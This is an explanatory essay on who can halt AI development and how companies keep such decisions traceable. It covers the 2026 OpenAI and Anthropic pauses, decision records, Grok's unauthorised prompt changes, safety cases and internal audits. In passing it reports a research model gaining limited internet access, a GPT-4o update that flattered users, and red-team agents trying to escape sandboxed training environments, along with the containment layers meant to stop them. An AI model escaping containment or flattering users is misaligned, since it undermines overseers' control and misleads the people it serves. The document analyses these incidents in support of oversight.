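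Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley disagreed after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that a carrier's crew followed rank in quiet periods, but deferred to whoever knew most when many planes were landing. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, thought a strong shared culture let people far down an organisation act on their own without acting at random. He and his colleagues later retold the story of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The carrier sent its airborne planes to land ashore until someone found it, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

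Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability theory to do well, since the military had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. Instead he found a long series of close calls, some of them partly caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that spread to other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

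La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. That narrows the dispute but makes it harder to settle. After an accident, a high-reliability theorist can say that the organisation wasn't reliable after all, and after a long safe period Perrow could say that it had been lucky so far. Leveson and colleagues criticised both sides in 2009 for confusing reliability with safety. MCAS fits their point because the software did what its designers had specified.

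Perrow's idea of coupling is the most useful part of this dispute for deciding where the power to stop work can help. A company that pauses a training run can continue later from a saved copy, so it loses little besides time and money. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them. Giving someone the power to stop training can therefore make an AI company a good deal safer, but the company has to rely on prevention against theft. Sagan's close calls are a reason to test the stopping mechanism, since it may do something its designers didn't intend.

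### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI described its pauses that summer in posts including *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* cover later events. The main sources on Anthropic, besides its chief executive's essay, are UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

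In the table, pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning is later training that rewards the model for good results.

| Company and date | What stopped | Reason given | Restart | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls | OpenAI |
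| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | After two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | 28 August, after new requirements were in place | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability | Case by case | OpenAI |
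| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 1 October | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns raised by its researchers | None reported | KTVU |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident | January at the earliest | UNN |
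| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | To let safety measures keep up | Not disclosed | Scripps News |

Neither company seems to have said who made any of these decisions. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout. Under its April 2025 framework, the decision would have been up to the chief executive or someone he designated, but the public can't tell which, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke to reporters about the August changes, but that doesn't establish that he decided on them. The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case, because researchers' warnings apparently reached someone who acted on them.

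The Astra pause of 7 August came closest to having a defined trigger. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical capability threshold, as Fortune reports. The night before the pause, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and it acted without waiting for proof. Unlike in the Columbia case, the burden was rightly on showing that it was safe to continue. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

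OpenAI's accounts of the other summer pauses are harder to reconcile. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, yet it had paused some work immediately after that incident. It also deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it, according to an OpenAI update (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused", while the company's posts describe pauses of particular kinds of work. The discrepancies may just reflect careful and casual wording, but an investigator would still need the internal record to establish who stopped what.

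Axios notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February. Its November delay therefore didn't depend on any written trigger. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. His company was willing in November, but without a requirement, a different chief executive, or Amodei himself under more pressure from shareholders, might not be.

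The delay was meant to last at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

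*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also points out that on 26 October the company had told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay easier to believe, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The objection about the restart is stronger, because the company will judge its own work: Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

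When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it relied on something closer to objective quality evidence. It had first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the flaws they found. But the company made the decision itself and told the public three weeks later. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

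*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies without anyone having to show that something has gone wrong, and its end date is clear. But work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Anthropic decides what falls under those headings. The wait also ends after 14 days whatever the company has learned about the model. It would be a better safeguard if someone outside the research teams then had to approve the model's use.

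### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years, thinks the whole approach is too fragile. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted it to learn from nuclear plants and airports, which rely on several layers of protection so that one broken machine or one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies work "with far less redundancy and rigor than this", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

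A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pauses of 2026 support the second claim, but they don't address Robinson's main complaint. He was asking for a second safeguard that would work when the first one failed, and several of the pauses came after a safeguard had already failed.

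His comparison needs some care, because a nuclear plant's backup pumps are useful only when engineers know how pumps fail and can place them so that one fire or flood won't disable them all. Two monitoring systems built on the same AI model could miss the same thing, and as Sagan argued about guards, a second team may make the first less careful. For stop decisions, the most useful redundancy would be a second person who can halt a run, has different information from the head of research and doesn't depend on her for pay or promotion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms provides some of this redundancy. It would provide more if any one of the safety, security and research teams could order the pause alone and a different team had to agree before the run restarted.

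## Keeping decisions traceable through records and approvals

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has told the public who ordered its pauses in 2026. It would be worse if the companies themselves couldn't find out. Staff leave, teams merge, and a vice-president may misremember what she approved eight months ago. An investigator can ask around in a company of 300, but needs a record made at the time in a company of 5,000 where most people arrived after the decision.

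### A filled-in decision record

The table shows a fictional record for the loosened chemistry filter, as the company might have written it the day before the engineer deployed the change.

| Entry | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version | Model 4.2, system instructions version 31, chemistry filter version 12 (replaces version 11) |
| Question decided | May users of the consumer chatbot get filter version 12 from Friday 5 June? |
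| Evidence seen | 212 complaints from pharmacists in May. A test with 500 dangerous requests: version 11 let through 5, version 12 let through 9. Not seen: the test in other languages, which is unfinished |
| Dissent | Mei Tan, safety engineer, wants a test with 5,000 requests first. Answer: the complaints are urgent and the change is easy to reverse |
| Decider | Daniel Ortiz, product manager, under authority the vice-president delegated on 2 March |
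| Conditions | Only 5% of users for the first week. The on-call engineer restores version 11 if reviewers find more than two dangerous answers in a day |
| Date | Thursday 4 June, 16:20 |
| Review date | Friday 19 June. Version 11 returns unless Ortiz renews the decision |

The recorded version has to cover the instructions and filters as well as the model, because the same model can behave very differently if either changes. The evidence entry lists both what Ortiz had seen and what he hadn't. Otherwise a later reader may assume he knew everything the company knew.

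On Monday the reviewer finds the four bad answers. The limit is two, so the engineer restores version 11, and the reviewer doesn't have to persuade anybody that four conversations matter. An investigator can then learn within minutes that Ortiz made the decision, that he had the authority to make it, and that he knew about Tan's objection. The investigator can see that the objection was sound, because a difference between 5 and 9 failures in 500 requests could easily be chance, while the same rates in 5,000 would have been hard to dismiss. She can also compare the conditions of the approval with the deployment log. If the engineer gave version 12 to every user on Friday, most of the exposure came from that and not from what Ortiz approved.

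The record can protect Ortiz too. Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975 showed that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone judging whether Ortiz took reasonable steps needs to know what he knew that Thursday, and a dated entry is better evidence of that than his memory or his critics' memories.

The record can't show whether Ortiz read the test results carefully, or whether the head of sales called him that morning. He might also have written it after the decision to justify himself, so the system that stores it should timestamp it automatically and prevent later edits.

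### From a proposed change to a live one

A decision record is of little use if people can change the product without writing one. Software companies have several controls that prevent this, and the filter change would go through them in roughly this order.

The company keeps its code and settings in a repository, which logs who changed what and when. Each folder has owners. Any engineer can propose a new filter setting, but it can't enter the repository until an owner approves it. A second person must review it even if the engineer who wrote it owns the folder.

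Somebody with direct access to the live servers could still bypass all this. So normally only an automated system should be able to change them, and an engineer who needs emergency access should get it for a short time, with her actions recorded in a log she can't edit. OpenAI cut back permanent access rights after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security reported in August 2026 that the company was also improving how it collected and monitored security logs, so it presumably wasn't yet satisfied with them.

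The next step is staged release, in which a few users get the change first. This limits the harm from a fault but doesn't make the fault easier to find. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and the chatbot handles 10 million a day. A full release would produce 1,000 bad answers on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would produce 10. But a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations from that first stage has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 10.

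The last control is rollback, a return to the previous version. OpenAI combined it with staged access when it let some staff try a model built for long tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. Rollback can be slow, though, and took about 24 hours for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

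Reversing a software change can make things worse if nobody has practised it. In 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that no second technician had checked the work. On 1 August, old code on the eighth server began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started running there too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

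The best published evidence on these controls at scale comes from Google. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 44. More than 25,000 developers were making over 20,000 changes every working day. The median change altered 24 lines, most changes had only one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. According to *Critique and Gerrit*, a post by Graphite, which sells review software, an ordinary colleague usually reviews a change first, followed by the folder's owner and an expert on coding style.

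Requiring a second person's approval therefore needn't slow a large company down much, at least while changes are small. It is less clear how many harmful changes it stops. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google valued review more for other things than for finding bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli classified hundreds of review comments at Microsoft and found that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. Neither study measured how many harmful changes reviewers stopped. But a required review reliably ensures that two people know about a change and have their names attached to it.

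A reviewer can check 24 lines of code by reading them, but she can't check a newly trained AI model that way because it has billions of weights. She can review the training data and the code that produced the model, but she has to rely on tests for the rest.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, works from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. In February 2025 users found that this prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

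On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI could give the time of the change almost to the minute, so it very likely had a log and knew whose account was involved. It didn't name the person or describe any consequences. The change seems to have been traceable inside the company, while the public couldn't tell whether anyone had answered for it. The word "circumvented" also suggests that the review was a rule people could skip and not a barrier in the software. February's incident should have been enough warning of that.

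In July Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. Because its prompts were published, outsiders quickly found a recent line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. But xAI blamed different instructions, in older code that also supplied instructions to the bot on X, and said they had been active for 16 hours. If that is right, the published file was only part of the record, and the new monitoring team was slow. xAI didn't call this change unauthorised. When a company approves a bad change, a complete record only makes it easier to establish who approved it.

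### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 left Portland, Oregon, a door plug, the panel that fills the space of an unused exit, blew out. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving had been missing when the aircraft left the factory.

In September 2023, Boeing workers opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets next to it. Boeing had a record of the rivets but no record that the plug had been opened. The clearest evidence that the bolts were missing was a photograph one employee had sent another. Boeing's system had already overwritten the factory's security video, and the NTSB never established who opened the plug.

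Besides hindering the investigation, the missing removal record meant that nobody had a reason to look for the bolts. Under Boeing's procedure, a record would have prompted someone to inspect the plug after workers closed it. In its June 2025 findings, the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for failing to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The instructions were too unclear for workers to tell reliably when they had to create a removal record. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened a plug before, and he was on holiday. Disciplining whoever left out the bolts would not have fixed the poor training, guidance and oversight.

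Configuration changes at an AI company can fail in the same way. An engineer who switches off a monitor to repair something near it needs to leave a record that prompts someone to check that the monitor is back on. If the company requires records only for "model changes", she may reasonably think hers doesn't need one.

### Facebook's data

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in an internal memo that the company lacked an "adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise not to use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared the data to ink poured into a lake. The news site Motherboard published the leaked memo in April 2022. Facebook replied that the memo didn't describe its extensive privacy controls and that it was wrong to read it as evidence of breaking the law.

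Two Facebook engineers gave similar evidence in a court case about where the company stored users' data. One said he didn't believe any single person could answer the question, according to a transcript that The Intercept reported in September 2022.

By the time of the memo, Mark Zuckerberg already had to sign the quarterly privacy certificates that the Federal Trade Commission required. The memo doesn't show that any certificate was false. But if the engineers were right, whoever signed had to rely on systems that nobody could fully trace. Decision records can have the same weakness. Managers may honestly record that they kept certain data out of a model, but their record is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of where its training data came from, which is much harder to reconstruct years later than to keep from the start.

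### Safety cases as records

The invented record lists Ortiz's evidence but doesn't explain why it was enough. For a riskier decision, such as continuing to train a model that can break into computers, a later reader needs that explanation more than anything else. A safety case provides it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists scope as a component, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties a case to a given context. A case for one use of a model therefore doesn't carry over to another.

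For example, the claim might be that no agent will reach the live internet during a training run. The argument could be that an agent would have to get through three barriers. In November 2026 OpenAI described using three: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that isolate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The evidence might be that testers tried to get out 300 times and failed each time.

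Setting out the argument this way shows where it is weak. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Agents that tried equally hard in 10,000 training tasks might then succeed in up to about 100 of them. The case would need much stronger evidence or a more modest claim. If somebody later finds a hole in the network perimeter, the case shows which part of the argument has lost its support.

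### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fairly full account of the operational rules. Once the safety case is complete, a colleague looks for flaws in it, writes a dissent and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in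 performance reviews. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if something new, such as a security hole, undermines it.

This fills much of the gap in the April 2025 framework, which didn't specify who approves training. Three separate vetoes are also stronger than an advisory group's recommendation. But two of the three people lead research, and OpenAI had merged safety work with research that summer, so the third may not be very independent either. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

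The compulsory dissent is a good idea, but OpenAI should, where possible, give the job to somebody who already has doubts about the run. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more and better ideas than people playing devil's advocate.

Under the guidelines, researchers look for the cause of a serious incident by repeating parts of the training with one element removed, or by sampling the model's behaviour again. Staff get regular updates and can apply to see the raw transcripts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI recommends keeping these transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. After the Medicare breach, the promise to outsiders is a real improvement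 if the company keeps it.

OpenAI concedes that these documents aren't yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says rigour is hard to achieve because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers didn't foresee. This limitation is serious because evidence about one model may not hold for the next, whereas an aircraft maker can draw on decades of data about how metal fatigues. thezvi thinks that even the full list wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about enumerating risks, presumably because a dangerous one may be left out. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, since a company that recorded only successful attempts would miss most of the warnings.

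The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It doesn't seem to have published a completed one, so outsiders can't judge whether the arguments are sound.

### What the European code makes companies keep

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific about records because, according to one of its recitals, information about a serious incident may have been "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. This happened with Boeing's security video.

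| Record | What signatories must keep | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model documentation | The model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, evaluations and their results, safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, root cause | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
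| Changes to the safety framework and to reports on each model | How and why the text changed, version number, date | None clearly stated |
| Key decisions in assessing and reducing risk | Enough to show the EU's AI Office that the company followed the code | None clearly stated |

A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier risk assessment must finish a new assessment before putting the change on the market. Companies must also normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Incident reports must state which of the required facts the company doesn't have yet. This lets staff report an incident before they understand everything about it, which OpenAI failed to do with Australia.

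The last row matters most for accountability and is the weakest. Companies needn't keep their key decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This avoids a pointless central archive, but a company could comply while leaving its notes scattered across chat channels and email until then. The code also doesn't expressly require companies to record who made a decision, any dissent or a review date, so a company that wants to know who decided what will have to record more than the code requires.

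### Safety clutter

The main objection to all this is that records become paperwork and displace the work they describe. In a 2018 article, Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers in Australia, and two colleagues called this problem "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and activities done in the name of safety that don't make operational work safer. They traced it to duplication, rules applied where they don't fit, and needless detail. Clutter builds up because adding a form is easy, while anyone who removes one risks blame after the next accident.

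In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan argued that organisations do much of their safety work to demonstrate safety to managers, regulators and customers, and that this work may have little effect on whether anyone gets hurt. They rely mostly on theory and examples and don't measure how much harm ineffective safety work does, but the Nimrod's safety case is hard to explain any other way.

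An AI company could easily create too many records. If 2,000 engineers each make three changes a week and spend half an hour documenting each one, the documentation takes 3,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 75 people. Worse, the people reading those records would soon stop reading them carefully.

Research on surgical checklists suggests that their results vary widely. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and others, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a 19-item checklist. In a 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101 Ontario hospitals adopted one, a change that could have been due to chance. Perhaps the Ontario staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list was meant to prompt. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, so the checklist may have been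 less effective than it seemed.

The door plug case best answers the objection, because the missing record would have triggered an inspection. It also partly supports Rae and Provan, since workers are more likely to skip a record if they can't understand the rules for when to make one. The sensible compromise is to let software record small changes automatically, as Google's repository does, and to keep the full form for decisions that are hard to reverse or that give many more people access to a model. Twenty such decisions a month, at five hours per record, would take 100 hours of recordkeeping.

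Companies should also remove entries that nobody uses. They can usually identify these by asking whether anyone has consulted or acted on them in the past year. Recorded dissent is an exception, because a company may not need it until something goes wrong.

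## What internal and external audits can establish

A decision record is useful only if it is accurate. A manager may write that a test passed without having looked at the results, and the company may believe this for years. An auditor checks the results. Auditors take no part in the decision and usually arrive after it, so they can't stop a bad release as a safety official can. Their job is assurance, which means gathering evidence on whether the company's controls are adequate and reporting it to someone who can change them.

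### The three lines model

Most listed companies, not only banks, have adopted the three lines model, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The first line runs the business and is responsible for the risks. The second, which includes compliance staff, supports and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, stays out of daily operations and tells the board how far it can trust the work of the other two.

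In the chemistry filter example, the product manager and the engineer are in the first line, and the safety team that wrote the rule on dangerous chemistry is in the second. An internal auditor would ask whether the company's rules should allow a decision based on a test with only 500 requests, but she wouldn't decide whether the filter was too loose.

Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. Schuett describes two separate reports to the board, one from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are and one from the head of internal audit on whether the chief risk officer's methods are sound. The model has critics. Banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis, so it doesn't prevent disasters by itself.

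### An internal audit, step by step

The head of internal audit lists the parts of the company she could examine and ranks them by risk. She then proposes a plan for the coming months, which the board or its audit committee approves. If the chief executive could strike items off the plan, he could keep auditors away from whatever worried him.

If the plan includes changes to safety filters, the auditor sets a scope, such as every filter change in the consumer chatbot between January and June, and a standard, such as the company's rule that each change needs a named decider and a second reviewer. She takes her list of changes from the deployment log, because a list taken from the decision records would omit any change whose decision nobody recorded.

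She then picks 60 changes at random and looks for evidence that people followed the rule. If 5% of all changes broke it, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A sample of ten would give her only a 40% chance. She also interviews the people involved, since a second reviewer's name in the log doesn't establish that he read the change.

For each finding, the auditor states what the rule required, what happened, why, and what harm could follow. The manager in charge sees a draft and can correct mistakes, but he can't delete a finding. He agrees to a remedy and a date, and the auditor returns after that date to check for herself that he has carried it out. Her report goes to the audit committee, which should also meet her without executives present and make the final decision on her pay and dismissal.

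### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Safety frameworks have committed companies to pausing work if their safeguards are inadequate. Schuett's main argument is that a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An internal auditor could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people were applying the framework seriously or only completing its formal steps. She could also ask which capabilities the company had never tested for, and whether the people interpreting a test had also built the model.

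He also suggests that internal audit could receive warnings from whistleblowers. An auditor doesn't report to the research lead who wants to release the model, but she works for the company, so an employee can show her confidential material without leaking it.

Schuett concedes three limits. Audits cause friction and may delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The quality of internal audit also depends on its staff, and few people know both auditing and AI. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they mostly show correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

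*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into a set of practical choices and distinguishes three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast, because people find new ways round the safeguards | High |
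| System | Logs, access rights, monitoring, protection of model weights, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can release a model or override an objection, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Most outside checks so far have examined the models themselves. This is the most direct way to learn whether a model is dangerous, but it can't establish whether anyone would hear about the danger. Auditing a company's governance is cheaper and is a better way to find that out.

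The claim that governance audits stay useful longest may be too optimistic for these companies. Gomez and colleagues assume that governance structures change infrequently. But Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect in under five months of 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its safety staff that summer. Gomez and colleagues also cite a figure of about one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, a company with a yearly audit would release about three models between audits. Short quarterly checks on a few important controls, such as who approved the latest release, seem more useful than one long annual report.

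They also describe a mixed arrangement in which a permanent head of audit inside the company hires outside specialists for technical work. This partly solves the staffing problem Schuett raises and lets the company give each specialist only the secrets they need.

### Whether any company has one

Schuett wrote that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, although he had only public information. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

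No frontier AI company seems to have announced an internal audit function for safety since then. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do, but neither appears to have described an audit of how it decides to release AI models. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares, doesn't.

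The nearest equivalent may be Anthropic's commitment in its 2025 policy to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. That would be a governance audit, but a reviewer who visits once a year is less likely than a permanent auditor to notice that a duty has disappeared in a reorganisation.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

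The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor no longer depended on the plant for work. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random sample of plants to repeat some of the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

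Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall.

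Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people. Back-checks can deter false reports even if they cover only a small share of the work. If engineers repeat a fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies five readings has a 67% chance of having at least one of those five repeated.

The experiment mostly tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Gujarat's regulator could also compare a number with a legal limit, and it could close a plant. Neither condition holds for most AI assessments. There is no legal limit for deceptiveness, and two competent assessors might disagree about the same model without either cheating.

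Random assignment would also be awkward while there are so few qualified assessors, each with a different speciality. Central payment is easier to copy, since all the developers could pay into one fund. Back-checks are easier still. A company could have a second group read a random tenth of the first group's transcripts and compare the two groups' findings.

### What Facebook's assessors missed

Facebook's experience shows how an audit's scope can limit what it establishes. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required the company to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

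In December 2015, during that period, the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data harvested from Facebook users. A quiz app had collected information about the people who took the quiz and about their friends, most of whom did not know. Facebook took no effective, publicly visible action until news outlets reported the story again in March 2018. It then estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

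PwC's assessors mainly checked whether Facebook operated the controls it had described. This method can establish that a company has a procedure for reviewing apps and that staff follow it. It is much less likely to reveal what an app's developer later did with the data. The public doesn't know how much Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, but an assessor who looked for problems independently could have found newspaper coverage of the case.

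The FTC changed the terms of Facebook's privacy assessments in 2019, in the same order that required Mark Zuckerberg to sign privacy certificates. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. AI companies could put the same conditions in their contracts with assessors without waiting for an order.

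### Why Wells Fargo's control functions didn't see the whole

Wells Fargo, an American bank, had risk managers, lawyers, a personnel department and internal auditors. Even so, between 2011 and 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 employees over improper sales practices, including opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Staff were trying to meet very high sales targets. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation and published the results in April 2017, after 100 interviews and a search of some 35 million documents.

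The bank was proud of its decentralised structure, in which each business head ran the business much as if they owned it. The branch network had its own risk managers, who answered primarily to the head of the business whose sales they were supposed to question. The central risk department had little authority over them for much of the period.

Each control function also handled its own cases separately. The personnel department looked at individual employees, the lawyers at individual lawsuits, and internal audit at whether particular controls worked as designed. The investigators found that these departments had missed chances to combine the cases and ask why so many people were cheating. In 2015 managers told a board committee that the bank had dismissed about 230 people, but directors learned the true total only from the settlements with regulators in September 2016.

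A company can therefore have all three lines and still leave its board badly informed. An AI company might have one team that logs attempts by models to get round restrictions, another that handles complaints and a third that investigates security alerts. Each team could close its own cases correctly while the total number of cases across the three kept rising. Someone has to be responsible for tracking that total, and an internal auditor with access to all three sets of records is a natural choice.

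### What the law requires and what companies have promised

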